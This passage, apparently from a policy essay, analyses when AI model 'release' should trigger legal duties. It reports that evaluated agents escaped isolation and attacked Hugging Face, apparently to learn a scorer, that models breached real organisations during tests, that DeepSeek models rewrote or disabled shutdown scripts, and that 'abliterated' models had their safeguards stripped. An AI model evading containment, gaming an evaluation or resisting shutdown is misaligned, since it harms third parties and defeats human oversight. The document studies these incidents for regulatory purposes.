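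Another rule, 21 CFR 812.7, keeps a company from using a study as an early launch. The company may not promote or test-market the device, claim that it is safe or effective for the purpose under study, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, or unduly prolong the study. For many devices, the company must then also notify the FDA at least 90 days before commercial distribution, whereas the executive order sets a maximum of 30 days.

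Few AI previews would meet these conditions. A developer usually announces its preview partners in a press release and hopes they will become paying customers. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview for real security work and did not enrol in a study of the model. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview as the first stage of a commercial launch.

Section 3(c) rejects the FDA's power to approve a product, but a legislature could borrow the FDA's conditions on the private stage without adopting that power. It could exempt a preview from a public report only if the developer did not advertise it, charged no more than its costs, reported what it learned and ended the preview by a fixed date. The fixed date would address the worry that a preview might go on for years. A preview like Glasswing would not qualify for the exemption, because its partners got the model in order to use it, unless the law had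 a separate exception for defensive work.

### Time for defenders

The best reason for a private first stage is that the same model can help both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw, but a criminal can use it to break into computers. The maker needs time to write, test and send out a repair, and many users will install it late. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the criminal may be able to attack before most users are safe.

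Early access gives a software maker a head start on finding and repairing flaws. Its customers benefit without ever seeing the model, because one repair can protect millions of computers. This partly answers the objection to using private placements as a template for AI, which is that outsiders bear the risk without taking part. If the partners are well chosen, outsiders also share the benefit. The order tries to extend that benefit through a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate how they find flaws and distribute repairs.

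The argument depends heavily on who the partners are, because early access gives defenders time if it goes to a browser maker or a power grid operator, but not if it goes to an advertising agency. The head start ends when another developer releases an equally capable model, and it does little for a rural hospital that can't install repairs quickly. The partners also have to keep the model secure, since a thief who got into one partner's account would have the same head start.

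Critics object mainly to the choice of partners and to the secrecy around it. A bank that gets a powerful model two months before its competitors gains a commercial advantage as well as better security. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether even allied governments could qualify. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration treats one party's national committee, but not the other's, as a trusted partner before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it without public criteria.

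The secrecy also favours large developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers were largely left out. A small laboratory that doesn't know the rules can't plan a launch around them. The secrecy could be a problem for the government too, since Semafor reported that companies it had not briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about the review.

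Outsiders also can't easily judge the reviewers. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reviews under the order may still be good, because the NSA's director decides which models are covered and the NSA has far greater resources. But the NSA's tests are classified, so the public can't see the work of either the centre or the NSA.

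Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that reason doesn't apply to the selection of partners. De Mooy's argument for publishing the thresholds while keeping the tests secret also supports openness about partners. The government could publish the selection criteria, such as maintaining widely used software or running critical infrastructure, and name the organisations after the preview ended, without revealing anything about how the NSA tests a model.

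## The case against using release as the trigger

Whether a partner preview counts as a release matters less if a developer's duties begin before anyone outside the company has the model. Some laws and proposals start those duties when training reaches a certain size, or when the developer's own staff use the model. Others regulate the company as a whole, so no single model has to trigger the duties. Supporters of these approaches argue that some serious risks arise before release, and accidents at two leading developers in 2026 are good evidence for this.

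### Accidents during testing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their cyber capabilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated the attack and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

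Rules triggered by release required almost nothing of OpenAI at that point. According to California, the agents ran on experimental versions, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to a third party. If OpenAI later deployed one of those versions, it would have to summarise its risk assessments by the day of deployment. But no duty triggered by release would have required OpenAI to secure the test environment in July or tell anyone that agents had escaped.

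SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents whether or not they have released the model. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July attack might qualify if using an unapproved message board counts as deceiving OpenAI, which is arguable.

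Anthropic's case is more mixed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By September, such incidents had prompted calls for tighter regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

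A release trigger required nothing for the internal model. Under a rule that counts partner access as release, a report on Mythos 5 would have been due by 9 June, when the model went to trusted partners. A report on any model that customers already had would have been due earlier. But such reports describe a model and its risks, and Anthropic's mistake was in how it set up its evaluations. Even a careful reader of an excellent report would not have learned that a later test could reach real organisations.

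In a less serious accident, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, gave this as a reason to consider mandatory incident reports.

These cases show that harm can occur before release or be unrelated to it. They are weaker evidence against the duties that release now triggers, because a public safety report is not meant to prevent laboratory accidents.

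Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had made a similar point before the accidents became public. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (11 May 2026) called pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient" and asked for incident reporting that applied whether or not a developer had released the model. It cited a Bloomberg report of 21 April that unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. This example is less convincing than the July attack, because Anthropic had already given dozens of partners access to that model, so a test based on outside access would already have covered it.

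### Notice during training

The EU AI Act already has a duty that can begin before release. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. The provider must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). This summer's amendments kept the two-week limit, as the European Commission's *Article 52* shows.

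The words about future knowledge bring the deadline forward considerably because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers plan large training runs carefully and allocate the computing resources in advance. Suppose Model M's developer decides on 1 March to train it with 2 × 10^26 operations, in a run that starts on 1 April and lasts 100 days. The developer knows on 1 March that the model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so its notice is due by 15 March. The run reaches that threshold on its fifth day, when there is hardly anything to test.

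The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, although the provider may add arguments that the model does not pose systemic risks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the provider must evaluate the model later, before first placing it on the market. This order makes sense because the Commission can use early notice to prepare for a model but would learn little from examining one that is 5% trained.

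The duty is weakly worded, however, because it falls on a "provider", and a developer becomes one only by placing a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that plans to sell Model M in Europe can hardly rely on this, since notice under Article 52 is clearly expected before a model is finished. A developer that intends to keep its model for its own research has a better argument that it never has to notify anyone, despite the recital on own use.

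The United States also briefly had a reporting duty based on training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure industrial supplies for national defence. Companies building the most powerful models had to give the government their safety test results and other information, as MeriTalk's *House Bill Looks to Make AI Models More Transparent* describes. The order's general threshold was 10^26 operations, and it covered companies that intended to train such a model but had not yet done so.

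In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the order into practice. Developers would have had to report on their development work, computing clusters and cybersecurity, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, so there is little public evidence of how well it would have worked.

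A training threshold can also trigger a ban on further training, as well as a duty to report. A House bill introduced on 24 September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would forbid companies to train or modify these systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During such a pause, the definition of release would matter only for models already trained but not yet released, which the bill would also keep off the market.

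### Use inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally before customers get it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that its team had used early versions of the model to improve training and help deploy later versions (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). A model with a hidden fault could therefore affect its successors before a release trigger imposed any requirements.

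California's SB 53 covers internal use separately from deployment. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office of another reasonable schedule. The developer must also explain in its safety framework how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Model M's developer would therefore have duties at step (a), when only its staff use the model.

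These duties are fairly light. The developer makes the assessment, writes the summary and may propose the timetable. SB 53 doesn't require it to publish the summary or wait for a reply. The act also doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether running a model in an evaluation counts. If it does, California might have learned about the risks of OpenAI's agents from a summary sent before July, but the summary would not have given the state power to stop the test.

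ARI wants the federal government to learn much more, and has published a blueprint for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco linked the blueprint to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Unlike California's law, the blueprint defines "deployment" to include internal use, so federal safety standards and inspections would apply to Model M from step (a). Senior officials could halt internal use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

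The blueprint also has a reporting system for automated AI research, meaning the use of AI to develop AI. On a timetable based on securities law, each covered developer would file a report every quarter and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would include the share of the company's computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the resulting work that a human examines. If Model M's developer found that autonomous work had grown from 10% to 40% of its research computing in a month, it would probably have to report this within four business days, even if it had no plans to release anything.

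*AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on these disclosures in late October. DiMolfetta noted that Clayton's task force was then working out the government's relationship with developers.

### Regulating the developer

The most thorough argument against relying on release is that the law should regulate companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that duties begin when a company spends a certain amount on advanced AI. Its sample text sets the threshold at $1 billion, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. Ball's own draft bill uses the same figure but counts spending over 36 months, so it would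 cover a company that spent $400 million a year, which the paper's version would not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using release as the trigger partly because release is hard to define. Developers often make a new product by fine-tuning existing models, combining them or connecting them to other software. A rule that required full disclosure after every small change to the weights or the API would be unworkable, but a looser definition might miss the changes that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found. Developers would also report major decisions between those intervals, whether they described them as a new model, a change to an old one or a new method of training.

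This would remove the problem with the preview at step (c), since the company would be reporting anyway. But someone would still have to decide which decisions are "major", and a company could dispute that word as easily as "substantially modified". The paper also relies on something like release in another example, where developers would publish an up-to-date specification for each model they have "made available to the public".

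Some risks have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might also combine two models that are fairly harmless apart, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a weaker model that can provide dangerous facts about biology. A rule based on assessing each model on its release date would miss all of these risks.

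Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. Regulators supervise a bank continuously because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, whereas a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it. The comparison works well for a model behind an API, whose safety depends on its host's continuing safeguards and monitoring. It fits weights that anyone can download less well, because the developer's conduct after step (h) has little effect on the copies.

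A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that a small company could one day build a dangerous model cheaply, though they argue that regulating the largest developers would still be necessary. This is a serious gap, because a company below the threshold could put a dangerous model online without having to report it.

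### Objections to earlier duties

Governments have less authority over research than over products. The European exclusions for research are one example. American states may soon face a stricter limit. A bipartisan House draft would bar them from regulating the development of frontier models but let them regulate models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The White House has argued, in a policy document quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump AI Framework Would Deliver 'Big Tech's Top Policy Priority'*, that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

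If Congress passed such a bill, California's internal-use summaries would be more vulnerable than its public reports on deployed models. State lawmakers therefore have a practical reason to keep a release trigger. The objection does not apply to Congress in the same way, and the same House draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the chances of any federal law are hard to judge, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and the form of their AI policy is still unclear.

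*Secrecy* is a problem because reports on unreleased models describe research that competitors and foreign spies want. ARI proposes keeping the filings confidential, exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and publishing summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, generally prefer public disclosure but accept that some sensitive facts should go only to the government. They note that developers currently have no duty to disclose most of this information.

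Confidential reports are also hard for outsiders to check. Customers and journalists can see that a company has opened an API, but not how its staff use a model internally. A duty based on internal use therefore depends on inspectors and on employees willing to report violations. ARI's blueprint includes both, along with protection for whistleblowers, but the government would have to hire the inspectors first.

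The *cost* of a duty that applies before release depends mostly on what it requires. A two-week notice or a quarterly report is cheap for a company that spends $100 million on training, one of ARI's two conditions for covering a developer. Government approval of each internal model would be far more expensive, because a laboratory may try many versions in a month but release only a few models a year. Reviewers would also be assessing unfinished models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities are hardest to establish during training. Fist and colleagues sensibly suggest that any measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.

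Critics of training thresholds most often object that the amount of computation used in training is a poor proxy for what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. It did well partly because it could use more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled whether the total should include, for example, failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

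A release trigger sets when a duty begins but doesn't settle which models the duty covers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use deployment as a trigger, yet they still define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Any rule limited to powerful models needs a cutoff of some kind. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a cutoff set too broadly burdens fairly harmless models.

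ARI has itself recommended different proxies. Its May letter cited the Carnegie paper and recommended covering developers based on their computing spending or revenue. Its later blueprint covers a developer only if it has spent $100 million on training in the past year and has begun or finished training a model using at least 10^26 operations. The letter's test would cover a company that spent billions on many smaller models, but the blueprint's would not. The blueprint calls computation an imperfect proxy and would have the regulator review the figure regularly, then move to a definition based on capabilities.

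### Keeping release alongside earlier duties

Someone who favours a release trigger can accept nearly all of these proposals as additions, because they serve different purposes. A regulator learns from a notice during training that a model is coming, and from an incident report that something has gone wrong. Neither document gives the twelve companies at step (c), or the bank at step (f), the test results they need to use Model M safely. Those customers need a report when they get access, and the release of weights deserves a separate check because the developer can't undo it.

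Earlier notice would also improve pre-release review. Under Executive Order 14409, the government may have no more than 30 days with a model before partners get it. Officials who had known about Model M since the start of training could have experts and secure computers ready on the first day. The developer could also reuse much of its work on internal risks in the public report.

Most of the serious proposals already combine duties triggered by release with duties that apply at other times. The AI Act requires notice during training and documentation when a model reaches the market. ARI would add internal reports but still require developers to publish evaluation results when they release a model publicly. On 9 September, OpenAI, whose agents caused the July breach, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Its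 requests included both incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

A combined system would make mistakes about the release date less serious, since regulators would already know about the model and would hear about accidents whenever they happened. It would still need a definition of release, because the developer would have to know whether its public report was due when the first preview customer logged in or when the API opened to everyone.

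## Where the tests disagree about the same model

Model M's developer may owe its public report at the preview or at the public launch, depending on which rule applies. The table below applies five rules to each step as if it were the first thing the developer did with the model. "Yes" means the step starts the duty or, under Executive Order 14409, ends the government's head start. Many entries are only probable. "Unclear" means the rule's text supports both answers, or the answer depends on a fact the example leaves open.

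The entries also depend on the following assumptions. Training took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the NSA has found that Model M is a covered frontier model. The developer's staff are all American, but the bank, the rival and some of the developer's customers are French. The cloud company is American and has data centres in several countries. The export column treats weights as a controlled item, as they were under the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, but omits that rule's exception for recipients headquartered in 18 allied countries, including France. The last column applies the adapted private-placement exemption, under which a developer does not have to publish a report as long as its only users are a few organisations that can keep the model secure and have seen its test results.

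| Step | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Export rules before June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Private-placement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Staff use | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Outside evaluators | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| (c) Twelve named companies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| (d) Paid API | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| (e) Cloud company resells access | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
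| (f) Bank's own copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| (g) Licence to a rival that hires the team | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| (h) Public download | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |

No step has the same answer in all five columns. At (d) and (h), the order is unclear because it counts back from a release to partners, which never happens if the developer goes straight to the public. For the export entry at (h), the regulations exclude published software, and the AI Diffusion Rule likewise did not control published weights. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a copy to one Singaporean bank, which the exception for allied countries did not cover, but not to publish the same copy on the internet.

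### The partners, the reseller, the bank and the rival

Suppose again that the preview at (c) begins on 1 September and the public launch is on 1 December. A developer that has signed the European code must give the AI Office its Model Report by 1 September. California requires the public report by the same day, and the government's exclusive access to the model also ends that day. Under the private-placement rule, the public report could wait until 1 December, while under the old reading of the export rules, neither date matters.

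A developer subject to several of these rules has to meet the earliest deadline. If Congress exempted small previews from a federal reporting duty, a developer covered by SB 53 would gain little unless Congress also overrode California's law. The exemption would not affect the European duty.

At (e), one company holds the copy and others use it. Under the export rules, the answer depends on where the cloud company keeps the weights. A copy in Virginia has not left the country, even if French customers log in to it, but a copy in Ireland has. Under the private-placement rule, the answer depends on the customers instead. The cloud company takes the model to resell it, and any business can buy. Under the executive order, officials might have chosen the cloud company as a trusted partner so that it could protect its own systems. Section 3 doesn't explain whether that choice also covers selling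 access to everyone else.

The bank at (f) is the smallest outside audience in the table, but it has more control over the model than any API customer. A bank with good security that has read the test results is close to an ideal private buyer, so the private-placement rule requires no public report. The export rules clearly treat the same deal as a release. The transfer test gives the better answer here, because the developer cannot monitor what the bank does with its copy or switch it off. How the order applies is unclear, because the bank counts as a trusted partner only if the developer and the government selected it together.

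In (g), the rival has hired the people who built Model M, so no buyer needs disclosure less. The deal is therefore private under the test in the last column, although the public is no better informed. In California, the answer depends on whether a court would read "developing the frontier model" to include a competitor's further training. Only the export rules could also apply to what the engineers remember. If their know-how were controlled technology, explaining it to a French colleague would be a release, whether or not the weights were shared. If a rival hired the team but took no licence, none of the other four rules would apply.

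### Harm through an API and harm from a copy

The old export test is right only if API access carries little of the danger that a review is meant to find. Its supporters can point to real differences between using a model through an API and holding its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who hold the weights can train the model for harmful tasks and remove code that blocks dangerous uses. They may also use the model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, where a monitored interface makes weaknesses harder to find. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, noted that people had already altered numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

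On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer known for giving its weights away, published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. Under the policy, hosted service and open weights need separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek may therefore clear a model for its website and API but never offer it for download. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the policy describes the decision as usually about which channel to use and on what conditions, and only rarely about whether to release at all.

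The company compares each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through controlled channels. It does so separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with a middling overall score can still lead in one of these. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describe three tiers:

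- L1 models are weaker than the strongest downloadable model. DeepSeek may host them and publish their weights after the ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest downloadable model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its "red lines", reduce the risks, obtain approval and consider releasing the weights in stages.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if it can document a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

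Every model that DeepSeek considers offering for download also has to go through tests in all four areas without the safeguards that the company runs on its own servers. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, this is because those safeguards don't come with the weights and the company has less control over later use once the weights are out.

If DeepSeek had built Model M, and the model led the world at cyberattacks but trailed in the other three areas, it would be an L3 model. It could go on sale through the API at (d) and still never reach (h). The bank's private copy fits neither of the policy's two channels, but the reasons for testing without safeguards apply equally to it. The separate approvals would also address a weakness of SB 53, under which a developer that puts the weights of a year-old API model online probably would not have to file a second report.

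The policy is good evidence that a company with a commercial interest in open weights takes the difference seriously, but it is much weaker as a guarantee. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. Its members come from DeepSeek's own management, product, legal and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu observes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with business.

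A model's level also depends on what other models are available. If a competitor published a stronger model, an L2 model could become an L1 model without being any safer. The defence is that only the added risk matters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds little risk if it repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. But the same framework warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm may follow. Several developers could each release a model slightly more capable than the last, and each could truthfully report that it had added little risk.

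DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) for a fee that did not depend on the results, and had no right to change or veto the findings. The model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down at a rate of 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the testing as black-box, meaning that the testers worked only with the model's inputs and outputs, so the two rates are not quite a comparison of a hosted model with a downloaded one. The researchers also stressed that they saw the behaviour in scripted tests, not in live use. Anyone had been able to download the model since 13 August, more than three months before the assessment appeared, so its findings could no longer affect the decision to release the weights.

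Fangcun AI, another Chinese company, got a similar result when it tested an earlier DeepSeek model. According to ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*, the model disabled a shutdown program in 39% of tests when warned that the program was about to run, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A provider that hosts the model can add such an instruction for every customer, but someone who runs a private copy can leave it out. Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so the figures may not hold in ordinary use.

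*Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, covers a benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism built to measure how far closed and open-weight models would help terrorists. The pilot results were poor for both kinds of model. They were worst for "abliterated" open-weight models, which have been altered to stop refusing requests and had almost no guardrails left. The ranking supports a stricter check on weights, but the poor results overall are a reason not to exempt closed models offered through an API.

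Others can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers. ynet reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using thousands of fake accounts to hold millions of conversations with Claude and training its own models on the results. The accusation comes from a competitor, but the scale is plausible, since 1,000 accounts sending 500 requests a day each would collect five million answers in ten days. If the developer then closed the accounts, the copier would still have those answers. If the copier publishes the weights of a model trained on them, some of the hosted model's abilities become available at (h), even though the hosted model's developer never went beyond (d).

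Such copying is usually partial and takes more effort than a download. How much difference this makes overall is still unknown. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones as an unresolved question. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

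Testers could help settle the matter by giving the same dangerous tasks to people using one model in three forms: the ordinary hosted version, a hosted version that customers can fine-tune, and a copy without safeguards. Another group would use the best model already available for download. Providers would also have to disclose how long they take to notice and close abusive accounts, since withdrawing access a month late does little good. In the meantime, the evidence favours counting API access as a release, because the reported harms through APIs are too serious to rely on the old export test. It also favours a separate check before weights leave the developer, because guarded and unguarded models differ too much to treat (d) and (h) alike.

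### What a small audience changes

Limiting a preview to twelve companies lets the developer check who they are and gives fewer people the chance to misuse the model. But each added organisation gives thieves another way in. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of losing control of an account during the preview, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, with twelve organisations, and about 41% with 52, roughly the size of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Bloomberg reported in April that unauthorised users had gained access to the model behind Glasswing.

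A small audience is most useful against ordinary misuse, because the developer can leave out customers it doesn't trust. It does little about a model that resists being shut down, since that behaviour depends more on the model and its instructions than on who the customers are. Twelve companies that run AI agents day and night could give the model more opportunities to go wrong than a million people asking for recipes. The 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the model having customers.

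The audience also rarely stays small. The preview of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI planned only days for GPT-6 Astra. In both cases, the limit delayed public access too briefly to replace a review. Mythos Preview is a better example of a small audience reducing risk, because Anthropic had no plan to offer it to everyone.

Even then, other developers keep working, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. The August 2026 paper *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* also found that the gap had narrowed considerably. If that continues, permanently limiting Model M to twelve companies would probably delay the spread of similar abilities by months. That delay is much more valuable if the companies use it to repair software than if they use it to write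 advertisements.

The case for releasing to a small audience first is even weaker for weights. DeepSeek's policy requires it to consider a staged release for L2 models, but such a release stays limited only while every early recipient keeps the files private. Stable Diffusion's weights, for example, leaked before their official publication.

A small hosted audience is therefore a fair reason to postpone the public report, provided the companies have the test results, but a poor reason to postpone the review. A reviewer who sees Model M before (c) can still influence which companies join and what safeguards they get. If the review waits until just before (d), an early customer may already have lost an account.

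Better records from previews could change this view. After each preview, a developer could report how many accounts outsiders had got into, how much misuse it had found and which serious faults its own tests had missed. If previews regularly exposed such faults before public launch, and outsiders almost never got in, developers would have a good argument for giving a small group early access after a lighter review. But if outsiders got into accounts about as often as they do after public launches, limiting the audience would provide little protection.

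### Contracts that avoid the trigger

The documented cases of avoidance come mostly from other fields. Drug companies rewrote their patent licences to fall outside the FTC staff's test, until the agency adopted its rule on "all commercially significant rights". Ralston Purina described ordinary workers as "key employees" to keep its share offers private. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips rented them in overseas data centres, according to members of Congress. The Justice Department's ongoing inquiry into Nvidia and Groq may add another example.

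There is less evidence of developers getting around AI release duties, because regulators in California and Europe have been able to enforce them for less than a year. The fake accounts that Anthropic complained of would be a case of a customer getting around a developer's limits instead. What follows is therefore mostly conjecture about what the duties' wording allows.

Under California's test, a developer could let an affiliate, such as a sister company, run a public search engine on Model M and argue that it has not made the model available to a third party. Banking and labour law treat companies under common control as one, and a release rule could do the same. It could ignore transfers within the group and count the first outside user of any group company as the developer's own. Purely internal use would still not count as a release, but a developer could no longer avoid a report by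 setting up a subsidiary.

A developer that uses a *reseller* has a single customer, which handles the wider launch. Resale through cloud companies is normal business, so the arrangement isn't evidence of motive. It matters most under a rule based on audience, because the developer could claim that its audience was one well-informed company. In securities law, the test for this is whether a private buyer is buying in order to resell. An AI rule could likewise count everyone who can get the model through the cloud company as part of the developer's audience. The European guidelines have a comparable rule for products that bring a model into the Union.

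*Long previews* are the most realistic worry, since one limited programme, Glasswing, already exists with no public launch in sight. Glasswing is not an example of avoidance, because Anthropic published a system card on the first day. But under a private-placement rule, another developer could run the same programme for two years and publish nothing. The securities rule on combined offerings would stop that developer from treating each new batch of customers as a separate private group, but it would not cover a single group that stays the same size and never leads to a public launch. The FDA's ban on unduly prolonging a study fits that case better, and a fixed end date would be easier to enforce than the word "unduly". Neither safeguard is necessary under European or Californian law, where the duty starts when the first company gets access.

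Evaluation agreements are the most likely way for developers to get around California's law. A developer could ask each preview customer to sign a "testing agreement", require a one-page questionnaire at the end and claim that evaluation was the primary purpose. OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors don't appear to work this way.

Patent law has long dealt with the same claim, that early use was only an experiment. In *Lough v. Brunswick* (1996), a boat repairman had made six prototypes of a new seal and let friends and colleagues use some of them more than a year before he applied for a patent. He called this use experimental, but the Federal Circuit disagreed, largely because he had kept no records and had not supervised it. A court deciding whether a preview of Model M was an experiment could likewise look for a written test plan, records of the results, the developer's control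 over the tasks, and an end date for access. The FDA's limits on promotion and price would add two more signs, because a company seldom advertises an experiment or makes a profit on it.

The premerger rule against avoidance devices, 16 CFR 801.90, could in principle apply to all four arrangements, but the government would have to show that the parties meant to avoid filing. Developers can nearly always give another reason for a preview, such as safety or a shortage of computing power. The Supreme Court's approach in *Ralston Purina* would work better. The company claiming the exemption had to prove that it qualified, and its motives didn't matter. Under that approach, Model M's developer would have to produce the test plans and records for its twelve companies. If it couldn't, the report would have been due on the day the first company logged in.
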